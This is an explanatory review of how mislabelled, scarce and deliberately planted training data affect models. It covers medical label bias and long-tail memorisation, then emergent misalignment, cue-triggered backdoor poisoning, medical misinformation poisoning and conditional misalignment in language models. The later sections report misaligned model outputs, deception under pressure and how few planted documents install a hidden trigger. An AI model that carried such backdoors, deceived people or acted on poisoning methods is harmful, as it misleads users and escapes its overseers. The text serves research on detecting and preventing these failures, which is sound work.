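When half of the outlines are wrong, no prediction can match them all, so the corrupted test exaggerates the gap. If all of them are wrong in the same way, the model learns to draw small outlines for women, which raises its score on that test. The corrupted test can also make a successful repair look like a failure. With half of the outlines wrong, the researchers got their model to outline every face in the style of the men's labels. This cut the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5, but the gap measured on the corrupted outlines rose from 11.5 to 12.0.

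The wrong labels also made the groups easier to tell apart from the model's internal features. A simple classifier could identify a person's sex from these features 92.9% of the time when no outlines were shrunk, and 97.9% when all the women's outlines were. A model can only use differences between groups that are present in the images, but wrong labels can make it use more of them.

Errors that nobody planted can have similar effects. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) used breast MRI scans that had tumour outlines from both experts and an existing program. The program's outlines were less accurate for younger patients. A model trained on the experts' outlines scored 0.040 lower for the youngest group than for the oldest on the Dice score, which measures overlap from 0 to 1. Scoring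 the same model against the program's outlines inflated this gap to 0.056. Training on the program's outlines widened the gap to 0.066 when the model was scored against the experts' outlines.

Older patients also lost accuracy, about 0.025 compared with 0.051 for younger patients. The program's outlines were imperfect for everyone, and the first model's internal features barely distinguished the age groups, so it isn't surprising that the harm spread to older patients.

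Machine-made test labels can also make a trivial gap between groups look certain. *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) evaluated a model that outlined bones and discs in neck scans. Its predictions scored 0.897 against expert labels and 0.973 against labels from another model that had learned from many of the same expert examples. With the machine-made labels, the gap between age groups shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6 but became statistically significant, because scores varied much less within each group.

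### Where group-specific errors come from

An inaccurate labelling tool is not necessarily biased. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), a radiologist checked automatic "No Finding" labels against the written reports and found only 64.1% of them correct. The error rate did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, so the label noise looks roughly even across those groups.

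Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passed through a finger, have well-documented errors that differ between groups of patients. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that the English health service had supplied for home use against blood tests from 903 intensive-care patients. At the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

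This small shift had large effects near the cut-offs that guide treatment. When true oxygen saturation was 92% or lower, the devices gave readings above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for dark skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin, depending on the device. False alarms were less common for dark skin. A dataset that used such readings to label patients as having low oxygen would contain label bias. The international standard for pulse oximeters relies on a single accuracy figure, and Martin and colleagues found that this figure did not vary consistently with skin tone. They tested critically ill patients, whose poor circulation may have made the errors larger than in home use.

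How easily a model can tell the groups apart would affect what it learns from these labels. Jones and colleagues could distinguish white from non-white patients in chest X-rays with an AUC of about 0.94, so a model that reads X-rays could learn a separate rule for each group. A person's breathing probably reveals much less about skin tone. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a model that learned to predict oximeter readings from breathing signals. The readings were higher on average for Black people than for white people, but the model's predictions differed less between the two groups. One would expect this if the model had learned a single rule for both groups, but such a rule may simply spread the oximeter's error across them. Checking this would require blood tests.

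## Why do labelling errors matter more in rare cases?

Even the smallest group in the mammogram experiment had 2,260 images in the category where the errors fell, and most of them kept the right label. But many kinds of case, together called the long tail of a dataset, have only a handful of records each. A wrong label does more damage in the long tail because there are few right labels, or none, to outweigh it.

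Scattered labelling errors that barely affect common cases can still cause failures in rare ones, which have fewer correct labels to outweigh a wrong one. Suppose that 2% of labels are wrong at random, that only two labels are possible, and that a model predicts the majority label for each kind of case. The majority label is wrong about one time in 13,000 for a kind with five records, one in 840 for a kind with three, and one in 50 for a kind with a single record.

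### Why accurate models copy wrong labels

Training a model to ignore isolated records that nothing else in the data supports could limit the harm from labelling errors. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proves that this makes the model less accurate on new data when the data have a long tail of rare subpopulations. The proof treats the data as a mixture of subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. Each subpopulation has a single true label, and the learning algorithm isn't given the subpopulations' frequencies in advance.

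In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Such an example, called a singleton, may come from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all cases, so learning its label will help with future cases. It may also come from one so rare that its label will hardly ever matter. One example isn't enough to tell which. Feldman's bound gives the cost of ignoring singletons:

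err ≥ opt + τ₁ × E[U]

Here err is the learner's expected error rate on new cases, and opt is the lowest expected error rate that any learner could achieve. U is the number of singletons for which the trained model does not give the recorded label, and E[U] is its average over possible training sets. The remaining symbol, τ₁, is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once:

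τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1−α)^(n−1)]

In this formula, α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The subpopulation's chance of appearing exactly once is proportional to α(1−α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average of α weighted by that chance.

Feldman's main numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. If there are two possible labels and a model does no better than guessing on the singletons, its error rate is 4 percentage points above the optimum of 8.5%. This increase in error would be negligible if no subpopulation had a frequency near 1/n, so the result depends on the distribution having a long tail.

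The bound above assumes correct labels. When some may be wrong, Feldman multiplies the added error from not fitting a singleton by κ, the probability that its recorded label is correct minus the probability of the next most likely label. A learner should therefore fit even a doubtful label if it is still the most likely one.

Suppose three singletons come from different subpopulations, there are two possible labels, and one of the three recorded labels is wrong, but the learner can't tell which. Each recorded label has a 2/3 chance of being right and the alternative has a 1/3 chance, so κ is the difference, 1/3. A model that fits all three labels will be wrong about one subpopulation, while a model that guesses will be wrong about 1.5 on average. Guessing therefore adds half of τ₁ to the error rate. The formula gives the same half, because 3 singletons × 1/3 × a 1/2 chance of not fitting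 each one = 1/2.

If three training records each come from a different subpopulation and one is mislabelled, fitting all three is still the best policy, but the model will then misclassify every future case from the mislabelled record's subpopulation. If all three came from the same subpopulation, the model could follow the two correct labels over the wrong one and classify every case from that subpopulation correctly.

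Real subpopulations overlap, and a model doesn't always treat their members alike, but Feldman's more general version requires only that the prediction on one example tends to carry over to the rest of its subpopulation. The advice to fit everything also has a limit, because memorising errors may make a model worse when the noise rate is high, as the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes. In Feldman's terms, κ is then zero for many records.

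Limiting memorisation, such as by compressing a model or protecting the privacy of its training records, can reduce accuracy most for small groups. Feldman calculated that, for a problem with ten labels and 5,000 subpopulations, one such limit would raise the error rate by about 1.5 percentage points with 50,000 examples and about 3.5 points with 10,000.

### Testing the theory by retraining

Feldman and Zhang (2020) ran the first direct test in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They scored how strongly a model memorises a training example by how much more likely it is to give the example's recorded label when trained with the example than without it. A score near 1 means that the model gives that label only because it saw the example. They measured the example's influence on a test image in the same way, by how much training with the example raises the model's chance of labelling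 the test image correctly.

Removing one example at a time would have required millions of training runs. The researchers instead trained 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the data. Each image was in the training data of about 70% of the models and missing from the rest, so the researchers could use the same models to score every image.

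On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorised images were a mixture of unusual and mislabelled examples, yet as a whole they were more useful than average.

The researchers then looked for pairs in which one memorised training image strongly affected one test image. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of those 888, only one training image had a strong effect. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, had the following effect.

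| CIFAR-100 test images | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 affected images | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The researchers had selected the 888 images for their sensitivity, so a large drop on them is unsurprising. But these images also account for almost all of the overall loss, which fits the theory that a memorised example mainly helps with a few similar cases. Some of the effect comes from how people collected the photographs. The strongest pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or pictures from the same series, but more than 80% of pairs had weaker influence, and most of those did not come from the same series.

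The experiment removed records rather than mislabelling them, so it doesn't directly measure the harm from a wrong label. But if a single training image often determines whether a model gets a test image right, a wrong label on that training image could plausibly make the model get the test image wrong.

A later experiment, in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), suppressed memorisation during training instead of removing examples. It used a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few training images. The model failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images, while its results on larger classes sometimes improved. This is good evidence that memorisation matters mainly for rare cases. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle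 new combinations of their features.

### Rare facts in language models

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found evidence of a similar pattern in language models. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, they counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

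On another set of questions, people with access to background text did best on the rarest ones, so rare questions weren't simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on the rare ones, because the model had already got most of those wrong.

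The document counts overstated how many documents contained the answer. In a manual check of 300 documents, only 33% had enough information to answer the question. Ten "relevant" documents may therefore state the answer only about three times, and one wrong statement among three matters much more than one among thousands.

Models have improved greatly since BLOOM, but they still have trouble with rare facts. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), it is well established that the rarer a concept is in the pretraining data, the more likely a model is to make up information about it. In the paper's own tests, models respond to questions about concepts that don't exist much as they do to questions about rare real ones.

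Scarcity can cause errors even if every document is correct. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analysed facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthday facts in its training data appear exactly once. The share of facts that appear once estimates how often a question will be about a fact missing from the data. A model whose probabilities match its training data will guess at those missing facts, so the facts it gets wrong aren't necessarily the ones that appear once.

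Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the data to raise the rate of made-up answers further, though a model can avoid guessing by answering "I don't know". *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reduced made-up answers by shifting probability towards facts the model had learned well, but this doesn't teach the model any of the rare facts.

When documents contradict each other, what a model learns depends on the kind of errors in the wrong ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured the right answer's share of the total probability that the model gave to the right answer and all the possible wrong ones. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%.

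A model of 86 million parameters scored 59% when the errors were random, so it had partly filtered them out, but only 49% when the errors all followed one false rule. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed a similar contrast. The model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. One consistent rule of a different design fared worse against the right answers, so consistency doesn't fully explain the results.

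If this carries over to rare facts, a model could learn a mistake repeated on two pages instead of the correct fact found on only one. Deliberately planted text, such as the false medical claims in the next section, often repeats the same false claim. However, Krestnikov's models were small, most of the experiments used maths, and none tested rare facts in particular, so the evidence is indirect.

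Kandpal and colleagues found that models no longer did worse on rare questions when they were given a paragraph containing the answer. Many current systems search for documents before they answer, which should help with scarcity. But searching can't correct an error about a rare fact if the only page about it is wrong.

### How cleaning can delete the tail

A common way to find wrong labels is to look for training examples with a high loss, meaning the model's output is still far from the recorded label. Correctly labelled rare cases also tend to have a high loss, because the model has seen few others like them. *SoK* (2023), an overview of research on memorisation, describes mislabelled examples and useful rare ones as statistically indistinguishable during training.

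That may be too pessimistic. *APEX* (2026) cites evidence that a model learns the two kinds of example differently during training. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) found that detectors distinguished them better after calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right.

The problem is still likely to be worst in rare cases. A mislabelled picture of a common object conflicts with thousands of similar pictures, but one of a rare object has almost none to conflict with. High loss is therefore a better guide to errors in common cases, where each error does less damage.

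*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) measured how many correct records such methods discard. When the researchers chose which images to remove by their loss, 75.3% of the removed images had wrong labels on average, so about a quarter had correct ones. The share with wrong labels was 84.6% for confident learning (explained in a later section) and 93.7% for the paper's own audit.

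Cleaning is worthwhile when many labels are wrong. Removing the images that the audit flagged raised test accuracy by an average of 11.6 points across 22 noisy settings. On clean data, the audit removed at most 1.2% of the images and changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points. Removing 1.2% of a dataset could still be harmful, because that is enough to contain an entire rare slice.

An average can also hide the benefits of cleaning. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used three detectors, all of which flagged the same 7,598 of the 870,514 apps. Removing those apps reduced the model's AUC by 0.0003, and correcting their labels made no real difference either. The paper attributes this partly to the small number of flagged apps, and notes that the test labels also contained errors.

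Researchers have sometimes measured the harm to a minority directly. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a filter that removes training examples to protect privacy. It used images of coloured digits, with most even digits in one colour and most odd digits in the other. The filter removed digits in the unusual colour more often, and the model's performance on them suffered more.

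The model memorised the unusual digits more, even though nothing was wrong with them. To confirm this, the researchers planted a marked record in each group and measured how much the trained model revealed about its presence. The result was 1.145 for the minority record and 0.043 for the majority one, where zero means no detectable leak.

Data pruning, which discards much of a training set to save computing time, can cause similar harm. *RCAP* (2026) compared pruning methods by their accuracy on the worst-performing group. By this measure, CCS and MetriQ, two methods that choose the data before training starts, failed completely on ImageNet. The paper proposes a class-aware method that keeps most or all of the examples from small classes. Even when it discarded 90% of the data, this method achieved higher worst-group accuracy than training on the full data, on ImageNet and two other image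 collections.

Part of that gain comes from a better balance between large and small classes. Keeping every example from a small class also keeps its wrong labels, so this works best when the labels are mostly right. *Data Pruning* (Freese and Theunissen, 2026) found that two popular pruning methods fail when many labels are wrong. These methods try to keep the most important examples, and a mislabelled one can presumably look important because it is hard to fit.

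Developers of language models filter much more aggressively. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines the standard pipeline, which keeps only 2.1% of the original web text. If each page had an independent 2.1% chance of surviving, a fact on 1,000 pages would almost certainly remain, but a fact on ten pages would have about an 81% chance of disappearing. Real filters aren't random, and a careful reference page should have a better chance of surviving than spam.

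But a page in a language other than English is less likely to be kept, because the pipeline includes an English filter. In a 2024 study cited by *FineVision* (2025), training models only on English image-text pairs raised their scores on Western-centred tests but made them worse for underrepresented socioeconomic groups.

Developers may be able to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that pretraining was surprisingly resilient to looser filters. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) recommends using quality filters to remove bad data at scale rather than to select a tiny "golden" subset, which would lack diversity.

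For smaller labelled datasets, *Geometric Manifold Rectification for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) proposes stricter conditions for deleting minority-class records. The method deletes a record only if its neighbours indicate the majority class with high confidence, and it never removes more than 10% of the minority records. If there are fewer than ten minority records, it skips cleaning. This protects rare correct records but leaves the wrong ones in place, so someone still has to check them by hand. Checking ten records takes very little time if that person knows which ones to check.

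## How few bad examples can change a language model?

In the studies described so far, bad records mostly harmed performance on similar cases. But a language model that learns bad behaviour from examples on one narrow subject can also behave badly on subjects the examples don't cover. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. Every example answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of these answers praised Nazi ideology or asserted that AI should enslave humans.

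Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for educational purposes. The same code can therefore be harmful or harmless as training data, depending on the request it answers, and a reviewer who looks only at the code would miss the difference. Misalignment also varied by model, from nearly absent in weaker models to about 50% in GPT-4.1.

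All 6,000 examples in that experiment were bad. A real dataset is more likely to have some bad examples among many good ones. Adding good data makes the model safer if the harm depends on the share of bad examples, but not if it depends on their number.

### Mixing good and bad examples

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers that mixed correct and incorrect ones in different proportions. They then gave each model 44 prompts and counted the answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Mild misalignment appeared when subtly wrong health advice made up 25% of the examples, while insecure code had to make up 75% to have a similar effect.

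The team also examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activations down into features that people can often interpret. One feature, named "toxic persona", responds most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models, so it probably helps cause the misalignment. With both the health and the code data, the feature was already substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment.

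Wang and colleagues warn that 25% isn't a lower bound, because earlier work had changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of planted data. A model can also score 0% because the test used the wrong prompts. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on mixed data looked aligned until a prompt resembled the bad examples.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o in four subjects, again with 6,000 examples, and varied the share of correct examples from 10% to 90%. They contradict themselves about small shares of bad data, calling the effects of 10% to 25% incorrect data insignificant in one place and reporting a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers in another. Their tables support the first description. The results below are for obviously incorrect examples.

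| Incorrect examples | Poor or dangerous answers per 100 questions: code | Finance | Health | Law | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions: finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 | 22.5% | 29.7% |

The models with 10% incorrect data did about as well as GPT-4o without fine-tuning, which gave four poor or dangerous answers on code and none in the other subjects. The models trained on code never gave a misaligned answer to an unrelated question, even with 90% incorrect data. The paper's misalignment table for health repeats the finance figures exactly, so it adds no evidence, although a chart suggests health followed a similar pattern.

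That would put the threshold for health well above the 25% that Wang and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Ouyang and colleagues set their models to give only the most likely answer to each question, which would hide misbehaviour that occurs only sometimes.

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that companies need extremely careful data curation. Two of the three researchers work for Invisible Technologies, a supplier of training data that would benefit if customers accepted this conclusion. Their best evidence is a drop in the number of finance answers rated "excellent", from 89 for GPT-4o without fine-tuning to 16 after fine-tuning on data that was 10% incorrect. But they didn't fine-tune a model on entirely correct data for comparison, so the style of the training answers, rather than their errors, may have caused the drop.

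Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, found an effect with a much smaller share of bad examples. They mixed bad medical answers into an ordinary instruction-following dataset of about 10,000 examples, then tested whether the models would, under pressure, contradict what they otherwise said was true. With 1% bad answers, or roughly 100 examples, the honesty score fell by 25% in one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and by 8% in another, Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the same models before fine-tuning. The team also tested general knowledge, maths and coding at some of the shares, and those scores stayed about the same.

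Results on a second test, which measures deception, are noisy. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5% bad data, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Someone should repeat the 1% experiment before anyone treats 1% as a threshold.

The experiments by Wang and Ouyang both kept the total at 6,000 examples, so adding bad examples meant removing good ones, and either change could have caused the misalignment. Other evidence suggests that losing good examples matters a lot. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on a random 5% of an entirely bad dataset caused slightly more misalignment than training on the whole dataset, so a small number of bad examples can be enough to cause misalignment if there are no good ones.

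Good examples can also reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model trained on alternating rounds of bad and good data. Misalignment jumped when the bad data began and fell soon after the good data returned. So for this kind of broad misbehaviour, the share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number.

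### A fixed number of planted documents

Deliberately planting bad examples, known as data poisoning, can work very differently. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more data, as developers usually do. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a cue phrase and to write normally otherwise.

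The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents but failed with 100, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The attack was about equally strong in both, so the documents' share of the training data did not determine its strength.

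The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests only when a cue was present. For a given number of planted examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Without the cue, the models still refused harmful requests, and their scores on standard tests barely changed.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour in a version of the experiment where the cue made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether behaviour planted in pretraining would survive the safety training that developers normally apply before release, so their experiments don't show that 250 documents could compromise a released model.

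The constant number may not apply to every planted behaviour either. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a planted preference that depended on the share of planted examples. A mixture of 2,000 planted and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 planted and 6,000 clean examples. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because 2,000 planted examples might already have been enough for the full effect.

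### False medical claims

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a standard pretraining collection, with medical misinformation. Models trained on this data were more likely to produce harmful medical text, yet they matched uncorrupted models on the benchmarks developers commonly use to evaluate medical language models.

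In one experiment, 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation made up one million of a model's 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%. They increased the model's harmful content by 4.8%, according to a passage from the study that Tangermann quotes in *Poison the AI Well*. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes 0.001% as the smallest share that had a significant effect. The model had 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

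The benchmarks included questions from medical licensing and entrance exams, and a total exam score can easily hide a decline on one topic. Multiple-choice exams also don't measure how often a model's free-form text contains false claims, which is what the reviewers in this study judged.

The researchers tried three common remedies. They told the model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuned a more heavily corrupted model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful text. However, the models had not learned to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on an assistant that has.

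The 0.001% figure makes the misinformation look more diluted than it was. The team considered 60 medical topics, and the dataset mentions each one well over 200,000 times on average, according to *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a news report on the study. If 2,000 articles about one of these topics each mentioned it once, they would supply very roughly 1% of its mentions, about a thousand times their share of the whole dataset.

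The news report also quotes the researchers' estimate that a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 such articles. The estimate assumes that the number must grow in proportion to the dataset. Souly and colleagues found no such growth, but they studied cues, and it isn't clear that the same is true of false claims.

### Why the thresholds differ

The smallest amounts of bad data that had an effect differ enormously between these experiments.

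| Experiment | Training stage | Behaviour | Bad share of the data | Number of bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, insecure code | Fine-tuning | Broad misalignment | 75% | 4,500 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, finance | Fine-tuning | Broad misalignment | 75% | 4,500 |
| Wang and colleagues, health | Fine-tuning | Broad misalignment | 25% | 1,500 |
| Hu and colleagues, Qwen | Fine-tuning | Dishonesty under pressure | 1% | About 100 |
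| Alber and colleagues, vaccines | Pretraining | Harmful medical text | 0.001% | 2,000 |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | Pretraining | Gibberish after a cue | 0.00016% | 250 |

Much of the difference probably depends on whether the good data contradict the bad. Clean documents don't contain the planted cue, so a model learns nothing from them about how to respond to it, however many there are. Like the Fujifilm mammograms, the planted documents are a tiny group that the model can recognise perfectly. Broad misalignment is at the other extreme, because almost every good answer in a fine-tuning set teaches the model to respond helpfully to an ordinary question. False claims about vaccines fall in between, because accurate text about vaccines contradicts them but the rest of the dataset doesn't.

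If this explanation is right, changing what a model believes should take more documents than attaching a response to an unused phrase. Experiments on planting false facts through fine-tuning fit this prediction. *Believe It or Not* (2025) typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to make a model treat a false fact as true, and less plausible facts needed more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested 40 false facts on Qwen3-8B. The rate of belief rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100 and 32% with 500.

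The consistency of the bad examples probably matters too, as it did for Krestnikov's small models. All 250 documents paired the same cue with the same response, whereas ordinary mistakes vary. The bad advice in the mixing experiments was also more uniform than real mistakes would be. Wang and colleagues, for instance, produced theirs by instructing a language model to give incorrect answers.

The training stage is a less satisfying explanation for why the share of bad examples matters in one experiment and the number in another. Fine-tuning sets are small and are used late in training, so each example influences the finished model more than a page of pretraining text does. But Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted examples mattered more than their share in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the stage alone can't explain the difference.

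Pretraining may explain how so few fine-tuning examples can have such broad effects. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including malicious ones, and that bad fine-tuning examples strengthen the malicious characters, so they don't have to teach malice from scratch. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the likely origins of the features linked to such characters and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

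In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue instead that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. They found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one misaligned model to another. Models misbehaved more on prompts that were closer to the training examples in the original model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues had also found more misalignment when a question had the same format as the training data. If Li and colleagues are right, a tester needs to know what the bad examples looked like, whereas a general change of character should show up on a wider range of questions.

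### From planting to accident

Most of these experiments used bad data that researchers had designed, so the numbers don't transfer directly to accidental errors. For example, 250 unrelated mistakes in a pretraining set are not equivalent to 250 planted documents, because an attacker can put the same cue in every document and choose one that appears nowhere else. Accidental errors rarely share a feature that is absent from all the good data. Accidental damage may also be easier to notice, because an attacker tries to leave the model's other behaviour intact.

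Evidence on naturally occurring bad data is limited. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text that people had written and saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Betley and colleagues point out that most datasets known to cause emergent misalignment are at least partly synthetic, and call for tests on data that no language model generated.

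Accidental bad examples can be consistent, though, because a faulty labelling tool makes the same mistake repeatedly and users can reward the same bad behaviour. Hu and colleagues simulated the second case by training Llama on conversations that imaginary users of an AI therapist had rated highly. The model's deception rate rose from 27.9% to 30.5% when 10% of the users were biased towards harmful advice, but was 28.8% when 20% were biased and 36.5% when all of them were. The increase at 10% may be noise, since the rate was lower at 20%.

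People also repeat the same false stories online. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Without needing a cue, the models asserted that people had been arrested for arson, even when they no longer repeated the inflated number from the posts. Misleading wording had this effect even when the researchers kept the number in the training text at 24, so correcting only the figures would not have removed the problem. Training the models on the truth afterwards restored the right answers to factual questions but not the decisions that depended on them.

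## Why can a model pass general tests and fail in one context?

A fine-tuned model can answer every question in a standard safety test well and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad part of its training data. Training examples rarely determine which feature of a prompt should trigger a behaviour. If the bad examples share a subject or format that the good ones lack, the model can learn to misbehave only when a prompt has that feature. Researchers call this conditional misalignment when the misbehaviour is broad.

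### How a context becomes a cue

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 600 bad answers to questions about computer security and 5,400 good answers to questions about other subjects. At least two rules fit these data. The model could give bad answers to requests for security advice, or it could give bad answers whenever a prompt mentions computer security, even in passing. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) explain the problem by splitting a prompt into the situation the user describes and the request itself. In this dataset, the situation alone predicts whether the answer will be bad. They argue that the model relies on the situation because it is a simpler feature than the request.

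Adding more good answers on other subjects doesn't help much, because the mistaken rule already fits them. Only good answers to prompts that mention computer security would contradict it. Image models have a similar problem when subgroups are easy to tell apart, which is called subgroup separability. The models could treat the Fujifilm mammograms differently because they could recognise the scanner.

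Mai and Kaczér trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture like this one and on equivalent mixtures with bad legal or medical advice. On general questions, 1.7% to 2.4% of the models' answers were misaligned. When the researchers began the same questions with one sentence about the user's situation, such as a remark about changing passwords, the rate rose to 11.5% for the security model, 16.9% for the legal one and 22.0% for the medical one.

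They tested their explanation by varying the good data. Each model in the table below was trained on 5,400 bad answers and 1,080 good ones. The figures show the share of each model's answers that were misaligned when general questions came with a cue sentence.

| Good data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half of those examples, each used twice | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
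| The same, with a sentence from everyday chat added to each copy | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| The same, with a sentence from the bad examples' prompts added to each copy | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The last three rows differ only in the added sentences, so comparing them gives strong evidence for the explanation, although it comes from one small model. Even sentences from everyday chat removed most of the effect, which suggests that the model had partly learned to misbehave after any description of a situation.

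A cue sentence also makes a prompt longer, but the added length can't explain most of the effect here. In the models trained with ordinary good examples, a matching sentence about an everyday subject led to misaligned answers only 1.1% of the time for security, 1.7% for legal and 11.7% for medical. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* did find that lengthening the standard test's prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment in two Qwen models.

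A model can learn such a cue without seeing any good examples. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three open models only on harmful medical advice. Every training prompt ended with an instruction to write the answer between two tags. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time when a test question included that instruction, and at most 1.0% of the time when it didn't. Rewording the instruction roughly halved the rate in one model, from 21.8% to between 10% and 11%, so the cue did not depend entirely on the exact wording. The separation was weaker with risky financial advice, where the models gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time without the cue.

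Format can matter even when the content stays the same. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks and insecure code as requests for advice. Training on the advice format, which is closer to the standard test questions, caused much more misalignment on those questions. Across the models and datasets they tested, changing the format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

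### Poisonous fish and insecure code

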